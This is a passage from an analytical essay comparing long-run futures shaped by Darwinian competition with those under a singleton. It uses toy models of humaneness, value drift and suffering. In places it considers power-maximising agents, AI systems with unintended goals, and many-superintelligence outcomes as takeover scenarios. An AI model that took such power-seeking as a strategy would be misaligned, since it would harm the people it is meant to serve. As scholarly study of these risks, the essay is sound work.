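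An extra 1% of speed is the kind of advantage that would confine the altruist to a small part of one galaxy in the earlier example. The altruist could keep up by burning galaxies too, but if that meant burning nine tenths of everything it reached, only a tenth would be left for people. Shulman's reasoning implies a smaller loss, because extra speed becomes less valuable as unclaimed galaxies run out, and the altruist could then stop burning and keep the last galaxies whole. How much it would have lost by then depends on how much speed burning a galaxy adds, which nobody knows.

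### Other handicaps of good values

Power maximisers are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists several more ordinary ways in which good values might be a handicap:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals do all three.
- The most effective methods may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but that is a short trial of only a few of the possible political systems.
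- Good agents may have vulnerable dependants, such as biological humans, whom they must protect.
- Preventing value drift, so that successors keep the values of those who made them, costs something. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can save the expense.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Less reflective agents may act sooner, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

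Some of these handicaps also bring benefits that partly offset them. An agent known for keeping promises can make deals that a known liar cannot, so honesty among equals may be an advantage. Honesty is less useful towards someone too weak to retaliate or warn others. Looking after every living human would take almost none of the resources of a civilisation with thousands of star systems, although protecting them from a determined enemy might take much more.

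Preventing value drift could put an agent at a large disadvantage over a long period. If checking its successors used up 0.5% of an agent's resources a year, and a careless rival skipped the checks, the careful agent's share of their combined resources would fall from half to about 0.7% in 1,000 years. But the careless agent gains less than this suggests, because its successors might want anything, including things it would have hated. It passes on its carelessness more reliably than its other values.

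Selection therefore pushes both towards and away from checking successors carefully, because careful agents leave more successors that resemble them, while careless ones can copy themselves and try new designs more freely. Agents may end up checking a moderate amount, with the most care where growth is slow and less where there is new territory to grab. If so, values will keep changing and selection will keep acting on them. Human history fits this loosely. Many colonies broke away from the countries that founded them and still spread those countries' languages and institutions around the world. The governments that police their subjects' opinions most strictly, such as North Korea's, are not the most powerful.

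### How dangerous power maximisers would be

A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that bad values can be a handicap too. Carlsmith agreed, and conceded that it was a little unfair to pick the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems. Sadists, for example, have no obvious competitive advantage. Real competition might never produce a full power maximiser, which is a reason for hope.

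Another questioner suggested banning power maximisers and leaving everyone else free. That would deal with the rivals Carlsmith finds most worrying, but it would leave the other handicaps in place. It would also be hard to say who was covered because, as a third questioner pointed out, the earliest such agents would be only partly devoted to power. Carlsmith expects gradual pressure towards greater devotion, because agents that come to value useful things for their own sake, as many people already value money they have no plan to spend, may do better than agents that value them only as a means.

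To enforce a ban, somebody would need the power to inspect and restrict every new kind of mind, and that power could be abused or could halt all progress. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least for power maximisers. A ban would also not restrain alien power maximisers. A civilisation that had kept its own competition mild would probably lose to them, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we will never meet any.

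A commenter on Carlsmith's talk finds this too pessimistic. Targets in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach, so the commenter thinks it about 80% likely that owners could easily defend what they hold. Leaving power maximisers alone would then lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That loss seems underestimated, because easy defence would not stop power maximisers from reaching most of the empty galaxies first.

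Even if defence takes few resources, it also fails against anyone who can destroy everything at once. Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be completely stable, and that a disturbance could set off "vacuum decay", which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. One reply in the same discussion puts the chance that agents could cause it at around 40%. If they could, a small group with few resources could threaten everyone, and even a community with secure borders would have to care what its neighbours did.

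### Cooperation within groups

Competition can reward agents who cooperate. Tomasik points out that the cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live separately but band together when food runs short. Ants cooperate in colonies, and in some supercolonies workers help queens they are not closely related to. People who returned favours tended to do better than their completely selfish neighbours, which helped tribes and eventually nations form.

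Competition between groups can favour cooperation even when cooperators do worse within every group. Suppose, for example, that each person leaves one descendant, plus a bonus equal to the fraction of cooperators in the group, but cooperators leave 0.1 fewer because cooperating takes effort.

| | Cooperators | Selfish members | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
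| Group A, after | 136 | 36 | 79% |
| Group B, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Group B, after | 22 | 96 | 19% |
| Both groups, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 158 | 132 | 54% |

Cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with more of them grows faster. If the groups continue as they are, the gain is temporary, since selfish members would eventually take over each one. It lasts if cooperative groups keep splitting and replacing failed ones, or if groups punish their selfish members. Human societies do some of both, although Tomasik notes that citizens compete with one another far more than the cells of a body do.

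This kind of cooperation need not extend to outsiders. A commenter on Hanson's *Long Views Are Competitive* argues that rivalry between states could save most people from a return to subsistence. States that kept their citizens above subsistence would have resources to spare, and states whose people were altruistic and followed rules would also be stronger, so both kinds of state would tend to prevail. The commenter thinks there has been too little of this rivalry since 1945, because the powers that founded the UN Security Council discouraged wars of conquest and so let badly run states survive.

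The commenter's main example, the European empires of 1650 to 1914, shows why the argument is weak. Their institutions spread around the world, but the commenter concedes that this caused tremendous suffering. Cooperation at home helped these countries conquer other people but did not require them to treat those people well. Competition between groups can even make cruelty to outsiders more rewarding, because whatever a group takes from its rivals strengthens it and weakens them.

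Outsiders tend to fare better when they have something to offer. A state that treats defeated enemies decently may find its next enemy more willing to surrender, and one that welcomes immigrants gains workers and soldiers. A group can also benefit from being kind to its own weak members, because anyone might fall ill, and people will do more for a group they expect to look after them. But none of these reasons applies to animals on factory farms, or to what Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines", parts of a computer program that might be able to suffer but could never bargain or retaliate.

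Markets have the same limitation. A questioner suggested that competition can reward goodness because firms prosper by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets weight people's wants by how much money they have. An AI that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips could trade profitably without benefiting any conscious being. Concern for the powerless therefore needs another source of support, such as powerful agents who value it for its own sake or who penalise those who lack it.

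### When the starting point still matters

Hanson thinks that people who care about the long run should pay more attention to competition than anyone else. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he points out that someone who plans only for the next 24 hours can neglect work and even betray friends, while someone planning for a decade cannot. Similarly, a firm with slightly high costs will probably survive the year but may not survive for decades. A commenter on the post concludes that we should concentrate on possible futures where competition is weak, because where it is strong, everything ends up in much the same state whatever we do now.

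But strong competition can have more than one end point, because agents mostly have to adapt to other agents. Carlsmith notes that there may be no single scale of competitiveness. Whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land. Similarly, a way of life that succeeds among humane neighbours might fail among cruel ones, and vice versa.

A simple model shows how this could preserve early humaneness. Suppose humane agents trade only with one another and spend 2 units a year caring for the powerless. Cruel agents spend nothing on care and can trade only with other cruel agents. Anyone whose possible partners make up a fraction *f* of the population earns 10*f* from trade. If a fraction *x* of the population is humane, then:

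- each humane agent gains 10*x* − 2;
- each cruel agent gains 10(1 − *x*).

Humane agents do better than cruel ones whenever they make up more than 60% of the population. Under the same rules, a population that starts at 65% humane will therefore become entirely humane, while one that starts at 55% will become entirely cruel. Selection operates throughout in both populations, but the starting share determines which type it favours. This is path dependence, in which earlier conditions affect a later outcome even after those conditions have passed.

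Humane agents are protected by refusing to trade with cruel ones. If they traded with everybody, they would bear the burden of care while cruel agents got all the same benefits, so they would decline however common they were at first. The refusal must also reach nearly everyone, because cruel agents beyond its reach could trade with each other. A large cruel society on another continent or planet, trading only within itself, would gain 10 units per member, while a separate humane society would gain 8. The cruel society would grow faster, and might eventually conquer the humane one or claim new territory first. A rule that did reach everyone would be much like Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code.

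Many human traits have survived hundreds of millions of years of competition. For instance, vertebrate eyes have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, while octopus eyes have none. Rebuilding the vertebrate eye would probably require many intermediate steps that made sight worse, so selection has kept the old design. Humaneness might last in a similar way if courts, trade and alliances came to depend on it, because a society that abandoned it would lose them too. But cruel institutions could become just as firmly entrenched.

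Random shocks can gradually erase the effect of whether a world began humane. Suppose that in any century there is a 0.1% chance that a shock turns a humane world cruel, and an equal chance that one turns a cruel world humane. A world that began humane is then more likely to be humane later than one that began cruel, but this advantage halves about every 35,000 years and is negligible after a million. For early humaneness to matter over millions of years, such shocks would have to be far rarer, or become rarer over time.

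Early humaneness could also persist without a rule that rewards it, if it slows growth very little and the contest ends soon enough. Suppose humane agents start with half of all resources and grow slightly more slowly than their rivals. Their share falls to a quarter once their yearly disadvantage, multiplied by the number of years, reaches about 1.1. That takes 110 years if humaneness lowers their annual growth rate by 1 percentage point, but 110,000 years if it lowers it by a thousandth of a point. After the contest ends, they will keep their remaining share only if they can defend it using few resources. Humane agents could keep their disadvantage close to zero by postponing nearly all their kindness until they were secure, but their successors would still have to want to be kind after thousands of years of behaving like everybody else.

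## How good or bad each future would be

Preventing an evolutionary future is worthwhile only if what replaces it would be better. Suppose human extinction has a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically reach has a value of 100. Suppose also that a singleton has a 72% chance of being good, with a value of 80, and a 28% chance of being cruel, with a value of −100. Its average value is then about 30. If an evolutionary future has a value of 25, moving one percentage point of probability from an evolutionary future to a singleton gains about 0.05. Moving one point from a cruel singleton to a good one gains 1.8, nearly 40 times as much.

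Nobody knows how good or bad each future would be. Some writers expect unchecked competition to leave a world without conscious experience, and others expect one full of suffering. More hopeful writers imagine something like wild nature, or a civilisation rich in minds, knowledge and variety.

### What a competitive world might contain

Carlsmith thinks that even the extreme case, in which selection constantly favours power maximisers, might be less bleak than people suppose. The inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so they would be extremely intelligent and keep learning. They might also keep trying new strategies, which would make their world more like a changing ecosystem than endless copies of one design.

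Whether the competitors would feel anything depends on what consciousness requires. Any mind that can model the world and itself and examine its own thoughts may be conscious, in which case a world of clever competitors would be full of conscious experience. If consciousness instead depends on some feature of brains that efficient work doesn't need, competition could eliminate it, as in Bostrom's mindless economy. Carlsmith considers the question wide open. He is less hopeful about pleasure, although it might turn out to be part of getting what one wants. He also doubts that good engineering would automatically produce beauty, since missiles, for example, are not especially beautiful.

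His general worry is that two things that usually go together tend to stop doing so when something selects strongly for only one of them. Assadi similarly argues that fitness and goodness are different properties, which would be perfectly correlated only by a strange coincidence. If the best futures are many times better than merely good ones, a future shaped by selection could fall drastically short of what was possible. Value erosion, a term Assadi credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, would then be an existential risk, because Bostrom's definition covers anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, as well as human extinction.

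Assadi's argument needs both of its premises. Suppose there are a million possible ways to run a civilisation, and that their fitness and goodness each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The fittest will typically be about 2.4 standard deviations better than average, which is better than about 99% of the others, but the best will be about 4.9 standard deviations better than average. If each standard deviation of goodness doubles a civilisation's value, the best is worth about five times as much as the fittest. If each multiplies it by ten, the best is worth about 270 times as much. Ending up with the fittest instead of the best clearly looks like a catastrophe only in the second case.

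*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives reasons to expect such large gaps. In one of the paper's models, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, one better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and the best in a thousand is worth 0.48. A single serious mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, can therefore remove most of the value of an otherwise good future.

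*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing, such as one where people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. The model can also make decent futures sound dreadful. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that our own world with the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible, so a world that nearly everyone in it was glad to live in could count as an "existential catastrophe".

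Assadi doubts that we could do much about value erosion, even if it would be a catastrophe. Competition is most worrying if deliberate decisions have little influence on history, and in that case our decisions to restrain it will probably have little influence either.

### Would its inhabitants suffer?

Carlsmith suggests that people might view a world of power maximisers as they view wild nature, which some admire and others find horrifying. Most wild animals die young, which seems to imply that suffering outweighs enjoyment. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tested this idea with a model in which enjoyment rewards success, suffering punishes failure, and evolution limits the biological resources that both use. Groff argues in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* that whether suffering outweighs enjoyment depends on how quickly extra resources stop making feelings stronger.

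For example, suppose 99 animals fail for every one that succeeds. If the strength of a feeling rises with the cube root of the resources needed to produce it, the model gives about ten times as much total suffering as enjoyment. If it rises with the two-thirds power, the model gives 99 times as much enjoyment as suffering, because evolution makes failure feel very mild. Groff sees no intuitive way to tell which kind of curve is realistic.

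*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* warns against assuming that evolution will dull any suffering an animal cannot avoid. The assumption fails for feelings that motivate an animal in the background. Constant hunger, for instance, may keep an animal searching for food even on days when there is little.

Digital minds might not follow the pattern of animals, because a program that failed could stop running without first starving or being eaten. But Tomasik argues that pain evolved because it helps animals learn, and that suffering seems to be an important part of learning quickly. Competitors under pressure to learn as fast as possible might therefore suffer a great deal. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, he considers whether engineers could build minds that respond to "gradients of bliss", so that a mistake would feel less wonderful rather than painful.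 He doubts that our successors would do this out of kindness. Under strong competition, they would probably build such minds only if bliss worked at least as well as pain.

### The case for competition

Competition produced human kindness, and this is the main reason for optimism in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), a talk about worlds with many rival AI systems. Friendship helps animals survive because friends help one another in trouble. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring, and anger leads animals to punish cheats. Many other species have similar drives, so societies of AI systems might develop them too.

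Competition need not make everyone the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced all the others. When one type becomes common, its rivals and predators adapt to it, which gives rarer types a chance to spread.

Much of this depends on conditions that AI systems might not meet. Beren thinks moral rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts for people who cannot work out every consequence of a theft. An AI that could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it might cooperate nearly all the time without having anything we would recognise as a moral value. A commenter on Beren's talk worries that calling these general drives "human values" is misleading. People who want human values to survive usually mean something more specific, such as love for particular people, and a competitive world could have some form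 of friendship and curiosity but lose these more specific values.

Hanson thinks too little competition is the greater danger. In his account, foragers used norms of sharing and non-violence to suppress dangerous rivalry, but selection favoured those who secretly evaded them. War later drove most cultural change among farmers, and capitalism drove it in the industrial era. These pressures were often brutal, but they weeded out cultures that worked badly. Hanson thinks they have weakened over the past century, so shared norms now change quickly with little to correct mistakes. He fears that our civilisation could decline and give way to insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish.

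*Neo Social Darwinism* argues that anyone who wants something to last long after their death has to promote things that will survive and keep supporting it, and that natural selection is our best guide to what survives. On this view, someone who values open inquiry, for instance, should try to build it into a culture that also grows.

Critics associate this kind of reasoning with war, racism and genocide. Hanson replies that it does not obviously support them, because aggression invites retaliation and the victims might have been more useful as allies. A culture can also benefit from keeping its moral principles even when it could gain by breaking them. But he admits he cannot guarantee that the reasoning will never support atrocities.

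Hanson is right that a culture has to survive to do any good, but his argument does not show that the cultures that survive selection will be better than the ones they replace. "Maladaptive" means only that a practice makes a culture less able to last and spread, and such a practice can still improve people's lives. If a repressive society with many children replaced a free one with few, the birth rate would rise but people would be less free. A commenter on *Neo Social Darwinism* makes a related objection, that explaining how people came to hold a moral belief does not settle whether it is true.

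A world government could make drift harder to correct. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers what would happen if governments adopted futarchy, Hanson's proposal to set measurable goals politically and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Today's governments seem unable to run the whole world, but one using futarchy might be able to. If its goals were to preserve itself and keep residents happy, it might block every rival while the population shrank to nothing, perhaps without anyone being unhappy about it. At 1.5 children per woman, eight billion people would fall to under a million in a little over 800 years.

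Competent government could equally prevent such a decline if its goals required civilisation to flourish. *Dangers of Competent Governance* therefore predicts that better government will widen the gap between places with good goals and places with bad ones. Under a single world government there would be only one set of goals, with no other place to compare against if they were a mistake.

### A singleton at its best and worst

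A good singleton could end arms races. Bostrom adds that if it formed before a decisive breakthrough, it could stop whoever made the breakthrough from taking everything. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, argues that such a singleton would also make nuclear war less likely and allow one worldwide response to a pandemic. To limit stagnation, the singleton could keep many different societies within its borders, so that people could still see which ways of life worked.

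A singleton could also aim for the very best futures, which competition would reach only by luck. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. But a singleton could make the same mistake in every galaxy. If friendship and knowledge are what matter, for example, it might fill them all with blissful minds that have neither.

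Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests a less risky route. If people came to agree on part of what matters, and could trade and compromise over the rest, groups with better values might get most of what they wanted without persuading everyone. They would need a way to enforce their bargains. A singleton could provide one, but a singleton that imposed one group's values would remove the need to bargain.

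The worst singleton would be a permanent tyranny. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan explained why totalitarian states have not lasted. Such a state survives only if its next generation of leaders still believes in the system. But while it has freer rivals, it must expose those future leaders to the outside world or fall behind, and what they see there demoralises them. A world government would have no rivals and so would not face this dilemma, which is why Caplan called movement towards one the great political danger.

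Not every permanent tyrant would be cruel, but a sadist or a vengeful zealot could torment people for as long as the regime lasted. Nazi Germany lasted only twelve years because other countries defeated it, and a world tyranny would have no such enemies.

Some singletons would fall between these extremes, being mild but stagnant. *Will World Government Rot?* notes that innovation falls sharply in industries that a few firms dominate, and that strict, internationally coordinated regulation has made nuclear power much more expensive. Global government may stifle progress in similar ways, though the essay leaves open whether a simple, modular design could avoid decay. Stagnation matters most to people who think the best futures are far better than anything we have now, and may matter little to someone who would be satisfied with peace and comfort.

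*The Polarity Problem* points out that humanity might survive among many superintelligent AI systems if enough of them shared its goals, whereas under a single AI its survival would depend on that one system. But a world without a singleton could also end in disaster, because many powers could fight one another indefinitely, with humans as civilian casualties. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how likely lasting conflict is.

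### If preventing suffering comes first

People who give priority to preventing suffering worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes three ways such suffering could arise. Powerful agents might cause it as a side effect, for example by running detailed simulations of evolution. They might inflict it deliberately, out of malice or revenge. Or it might occur naturally, as it does among wild animals, without anyone caring enough to prevent it.

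All three could happen in either future. Competition makes side effects and neglect hard to prevent, because any group that spends resources to prevent them may fall behind. A singleton could forbid all three everywhere, or it could inflict the suffering itself. Tomasik is on the whole more optimistic about a future without Darwinian competition, though he expects it to be far from ideal.

For someone who cares only about suffering, the choice between a singleton and competition depends on how likely the singleton is to be cruel. Suppose that a good singleton would contain no suffering and that a cruel one would contain five times as much as an evolutionary future. This person should then prefer a singleton if the chance of a cruel one is below 20%. If a cruel singleton would contain 100 times as much, that chance would have to be below 1%. If competition would lead to a world without consciousness,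 that world would contain no suffering, so a singleton could never be the better choice. Anyone who values happiness, however, would consider that world about as bad as extinction.

Most people who emphasise suffering also give some weight to happiness, so they must decide how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering. Shulman (2012) argues that pleasure and pain seem to take about equal resources to produce, judging by the choices people make and the amount of brain-like hardware involved. Ordinary utilitarians and those who emphasise suffering then differ in the trade-off they would accept. A world with 50 times as much happiness as suffering is excellent if one unit of happiness outweighs one unit of suffering, but terrible if it takes 100. Knutsson replies that hardware for pain might be easier to build or need fewer resources to build than hardware for pleasure, even if the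 two use equal energy. If so, a careless or hostile civilisation could create suffering more easily than a kind one could create happiness.

### If variety and independence matter most

For pluralists, a good world contains many ways of life and lets people choose between them. In *Reason*, the law professor Ilya Somin opposes world government because nobody could escape it. People can now "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country, and governments have to compete to keep them. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he adds that free societies set an example for others. The success of Western countries helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and Spain and Portugal's change to democracy probably encouraged Latin America to follow.

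His argument is strong against a uniform world state, but weaker against a singleton that lets people move between very different societies. That variety would still depend on the singleton continuing to allow it, so pluralists would want limits on its power that it could not easily remove.

Competition can also reduce variety. Somin objects to a proposed 15% minimum tax on multinational companies because it would stop countries competing to offer lower rates. But the same competition puts pressure on countries that would rather have high taxes and generous public services to cut them. Beren's plankton example shows that competition can sustain many ways of making a living, but not that these would include the ones people care about, such as monasteries and universities.

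### Which rankings depend on moral views

The table compares futures of similar size and duration.

| Future | Happiness and suffering count equally | Only suffering matters | Variety and independence matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane singleton containing many societies | Among the best | Among the best if it prevents nearly all suffering | Good if people can move freely |
| Comfortable but uniform singleton | Good, perhaps far short of the best | Among the best | Poor |
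| Competition among happy, varied minds | Good | Bad if some still suffer greatly | Among the best |
| Competition without consciousness | Like extinction | Among the best | Like extinction, for most pluralists |
| Competition with more suffering than happiness | Worse than extinction | Very bad | Bad |
| Permanent cruel singleton | Worst | Worst | Worst |

A permanent cruel singleton comes last on all three views, and a humane singleton containing many societies is good or better on all three. The size of each future could change this ranking, because a tyranny confined to Earth might cause far less suffering than competition that spread miserable minds across a galaxy.

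Judgements about the middle of the table depend much more on moral views, as does the choice between competition in general and a singleton whose character nobody can predict. Trying to create a singleton probably makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two gambles that differ in a similar way. The cautious one has a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

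With values from one of their examples, where 1 is the best feasible future and dystopia is the worst, the ambitious gamble is worth 0.6 and the cautious one 0.05 if value grows without limit as civilisation gains resources. If both goodness and badness have limits, the cautious gamble is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one 0.6. If only goodness has a limit, a 10% chance of dystopia outweighs everything else and makes the ambitious gamble far worse than extinction.

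## How much a civilisation's humaneness counts in each future

A more humane civilisation might improve either future or change which one arrives. A small model helps to separate these effects and shows which assumptions matter most, though its numbers are only illustrative.

### A model of the two futures

Let *h* be how humane civilisation is when its long-run course becomes fixed, from 0 for complete barbarity to 1 for the most humane society we could realistically have. Let *p* be the chance of a singleton, *S* the value of that singleton, and *D* the value of an evolutionary (Darwinian) future. As before, extinction is worth 0 and the best future we could realistically reach is worth 100. If we ignore extinction for the moment, the expected value of the future is

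*pS* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

Humaneness might affect *S*, *D* and *p*. A prime means the rate at which something changes as *h* rises, so if *S*′ is 60, raising *h* by 0.1 adds 6 points to *S*. A small rise in *h* changes the expected value at the rate

*pS*′ + (1 − *p*)*D*′ + *p*′(*S* − *D*).

Each term describes a different effect:

- *pS*′: a more humane society may produce a better singleton. This matters more if a singleton is likely.
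- (1 − *p*)*D*′: a more humane society may also make an evolutionary future better. This matters more if a singleton is unlikely.
- *p*′(*S* − *D*): humaneness may make a singleton more or less likely, which is good if it favours the better future and bad if it favours the worse one.

Suppose that *S* = 20 + 60*h* and *D* = 30 + 5*h*. A singleton is then worth between 20 and 80, and an evolutionary future between 30 and 35. These formulas assume that humaneness matters twelve times as much under a singleton, so they are not evidence that it does.

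If *h* falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the value of a singleton falls from 62 to 50 and the value of an evolutionary future falls from 33.5 to 32.5. The expected loss depends on how likely a singleton is.

| Chance of a singleton | Expected value at *h* = 0.7 | Expected value at *h* = 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.35 | 34.25 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 47.75 | 41.25 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.15 | 48.25 | 10.9 |

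Nobody can estimate *p* with much confidence, and the loss in the bottom row is about five times the loss in the top row. But every row has a loss, so even someone with no idea which future will arrive has a reason to want civilisation to be humane.

### Humaneness under competition

According to the simple argument, humaneness makes no difference in the long run if competition decides the outcome, which means *D*′ is zero in the model. In the example, *D*′ is slightly above zero, and even this small value has a noticeable effect when competition is likely. In the top row, the evolutionary future accounts for 0.9 of the 2.1 points lost because it has a 90% chance of happening.

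A small fraction of a very large future can also hold a great deal of value. If the best realistic future contained a quadrillion good lives, and value were proportional to their number, one point out of 100 would be worth ten trillion good lives.

*D*′ could be much larger if early humaneness affects which way of life prevails. In the earlier trading example, humane agents took over if they began with more than 60% of the population and otherwise died out. Suppose whole civilisations behave similarly, so that an evolutionary future is worth 50 if *h* is above 0.6 and 15 if not. A fall in *h* from 0.7 to 0.5 then lowers the value of the future by 35 points under competition and 12 under a singleton. The expected loss is 32.7 points if *p* is 0.1 and 14.3 if *p* is 0.9, so humaneness matters more when competition is likely.

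With such a threshold, many changes in humaneness would also have no lasting effect under competition. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, would make no difference to the evolutionary future, because cruelty would win from either starting point. And if random shocks eventually erase every trace of the starting point, *D*′ is close to zero. Competition therefore makes humaneness irrelevant only under certain conditions.

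### Humaneness under a singleton

A society's humaneness is decisive under a singleton only if the founders share it and the singleton preserves it, and neither is certain.

Suppose only a quarter of the founders' humaneness comes from their society, and the rest from their own characters or from how they gained power. A fall of 0.2 in the society's *h* then lowers the founders' *h* by only 0.05, and the value of the singleton by 3 points instead of 12. With *p* at 0.5, the expected loss is 2.0 points instead of 6.5. The loss would be about the same if founders fully shared their society's values but a singleton had only a 10% chance of forming.

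If the singleton also had only an even chance of keeping its founders' values, and otherwise turned out the same regardless of those values, its expected value would fall by 1.5 points. An evolutionary future loses 1 point in the same example, so humaneness would matter nearly as much there as under a singleton. Someone who expects a coup, or an AI system with goals nobody intended, should therefore not assume that a singleton makes the general public's morals decisive.

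Humaneness would also matter less if most singletons eventually reached the same outcome. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi compare this to an object that comes close enough to a planet for gravity to capture it.

They consider an economic argument for the idea. People who become enormously rich run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but they can always spend more on doing good. Even rulers with only a weak wish to do good might therefore spend nearly everything on it.

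MacAskill and Assadi do not find this convincing. Some selfish desires have no natural limit. A ruler might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for their own sake. Rulers who want to do good may also be wrong about what is good, and use a galaxy's resources to build temples to their god.

Suppose the idea is right, though, and a singleton is eventually worth 90 above some threshold of humaneness and 10 below it. If the threshold is 0.3, a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 does no lasting harm, but a fall from 0.35 to 0.25 lowers the singleton's eventual value by 80 points. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so any fall risks crossing it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of a singleton is 10 + 80*h*, and a fall of 0.2 lowers that value by 16 points wherever the fall starts. That is more than the 12 points lost in the original example,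 so believing in a threshold justifies complacency only if we are confident of being well above it.

### Stability under humane and cruel rule

In the model, stability has no long-run value of its own, because peace and working institutions preserve cruel societies as well as humane ones.

Suppose an upheaval would leave any society with an *h* of 0.4 on average, and that *p* is 0.5. Without the upheaval, the future is worth 47.75 if the society is humane and stays at 0.7, and 28.25 if it is cruel and stays at 0.1. After an upheaval, it is worth 38 either way. Preventing the upheaval therefore gains 9.75 points in the humane society and loses 9.75 in the cruel one.

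Tomasik's case for preventing catastrophes in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay depends on comparing present society with what might replace it. He describes a catastrophe that set civilisation far back as a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society would develop again. Because present society is unusually humane, he thinks the new conditions could easily be a lot worse. The same argument would not have given the helots, whom Sparta subjugated, a reason to want Sparta to last.

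This is not an argument for starting wars against cruel states. The model's score leaves out the people an upheaval would kill, and an upheaval could also end civilisation. If the chance of ending civilisation were above about 26%, keeping the cruel society stable would be better for the long run even by the model's score. Stability also gives cruel regimes time to reform without a violent collapse, as they sometimes do.

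Stability may also affect which future arrives, because a regime that lasts has more time to become dominant. If the extra time raised the chance of a singleton by ten percentage points, the expected value would rise by 2.85 points when *h* is 0.7 but fall by 0.45 when *h* is 0.1. So stability is most valuable where society is already humane or becoming more so.

### Changing which future arrives

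Humaneness may also help societies cooperate, which would make it easier to bring competition under control, but this effect accounts for the smaller part of the loss in the following example. Suppose that the fall in *h* from 0.7 to 0.5 also makes governments trust one another less, cutting the chance of a singleton, *p*, from 0.5 to 0.4. The expected value then falls from 47.75 to 39.5, a loss of 8.25 points. But 6.5 of those points would have been lost even if *p* had stayed the same, so the change in *p* adds only 1.75. For the change in *p* to add as much as 6.5 points, *p* would have to fall to about 0.13.

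Humaneness might also make a singleton less likely, because a humane society may be less willing to conquer its rivals or put everyone under surveillance. However, it may also find it easier to agree to a world government. If the fall in *h* raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, the total loss would shrink to 4.75 points.

Even if we knew how humaneness affected *p*, we would still need to know which future was better. With the original formulas, the two futures are equally good when *h* is about 0.18. Below that level the singleton is worse, so making a singleton more likely does harm.

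That crossover point depends heavily on how bad a cruel singleton would be. The original formulas give the singleton of a completely barbaric society a value of 20, which is mild for a permanent tyranny. If that singleton were worth −100 instead, and the most humane one were still worth 80, the formula would be *S* = −100 + 180*h* and the crossover point would rise to about 0.74. A fairly humane society with an *h* of 0.7 would then do harm by making a singleton more likely. It would still do good by becoming more humane. The fall from 0.7 to 0.5 would mean a loss of 18.5 points instead of 6.5.

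This is a good reason to make civilisation more humane before trying to choose between the two futures. As long as humaneness makes neither future worse and has little effect on *p*, increasing it helps whatever the chance of a singleton. Promoting a singleton may do great good or great harm, depending on facts nobody knows.

The effect on *p* would still matter most in some cases. Suppose careful thought led every singleton to the same good outcome, worth 80, and competition always led to a future worth 10. Humaneness could then make a difference only by changing which future came about, and each ten percentage points of *p* would be worth 7 points.

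### Trajectory change and extinction

People who care about the distant future disagree about whether to focus on improving it or on making sure that civilisation survives. Attempts to improve it are often called trajectory changes. According to *Past and future trajectory changes*, such a change must have morally significant and extremely long-lasting effects, must work by some means other than preventing an existential catastrophe, and must not be something that would have happened a bit later anyway.

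Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2013 for a broader aim. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, describe Beckstead as favouring any action that improves civilisation's long-term course, while suggesting tentatively that preventing lasting catastrophes might be the most effective way to do it.

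Baum and colleagues also point out that people's priorities depend on what they think can alter the long run. If only extinction can alter it, preventing extinction should come first. If nothing we do can alter it in ways we understand, we might as well concentrate on improving lives in the near term.

MacAskill and Assadi continue Beckstead's challenge to Maxipok. They divide the benefit of an action into two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the value of the future if we avoid it, the benefit is

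(new *P* − old *P*) × old *K* + new *P* × (new *K* − old *K*).

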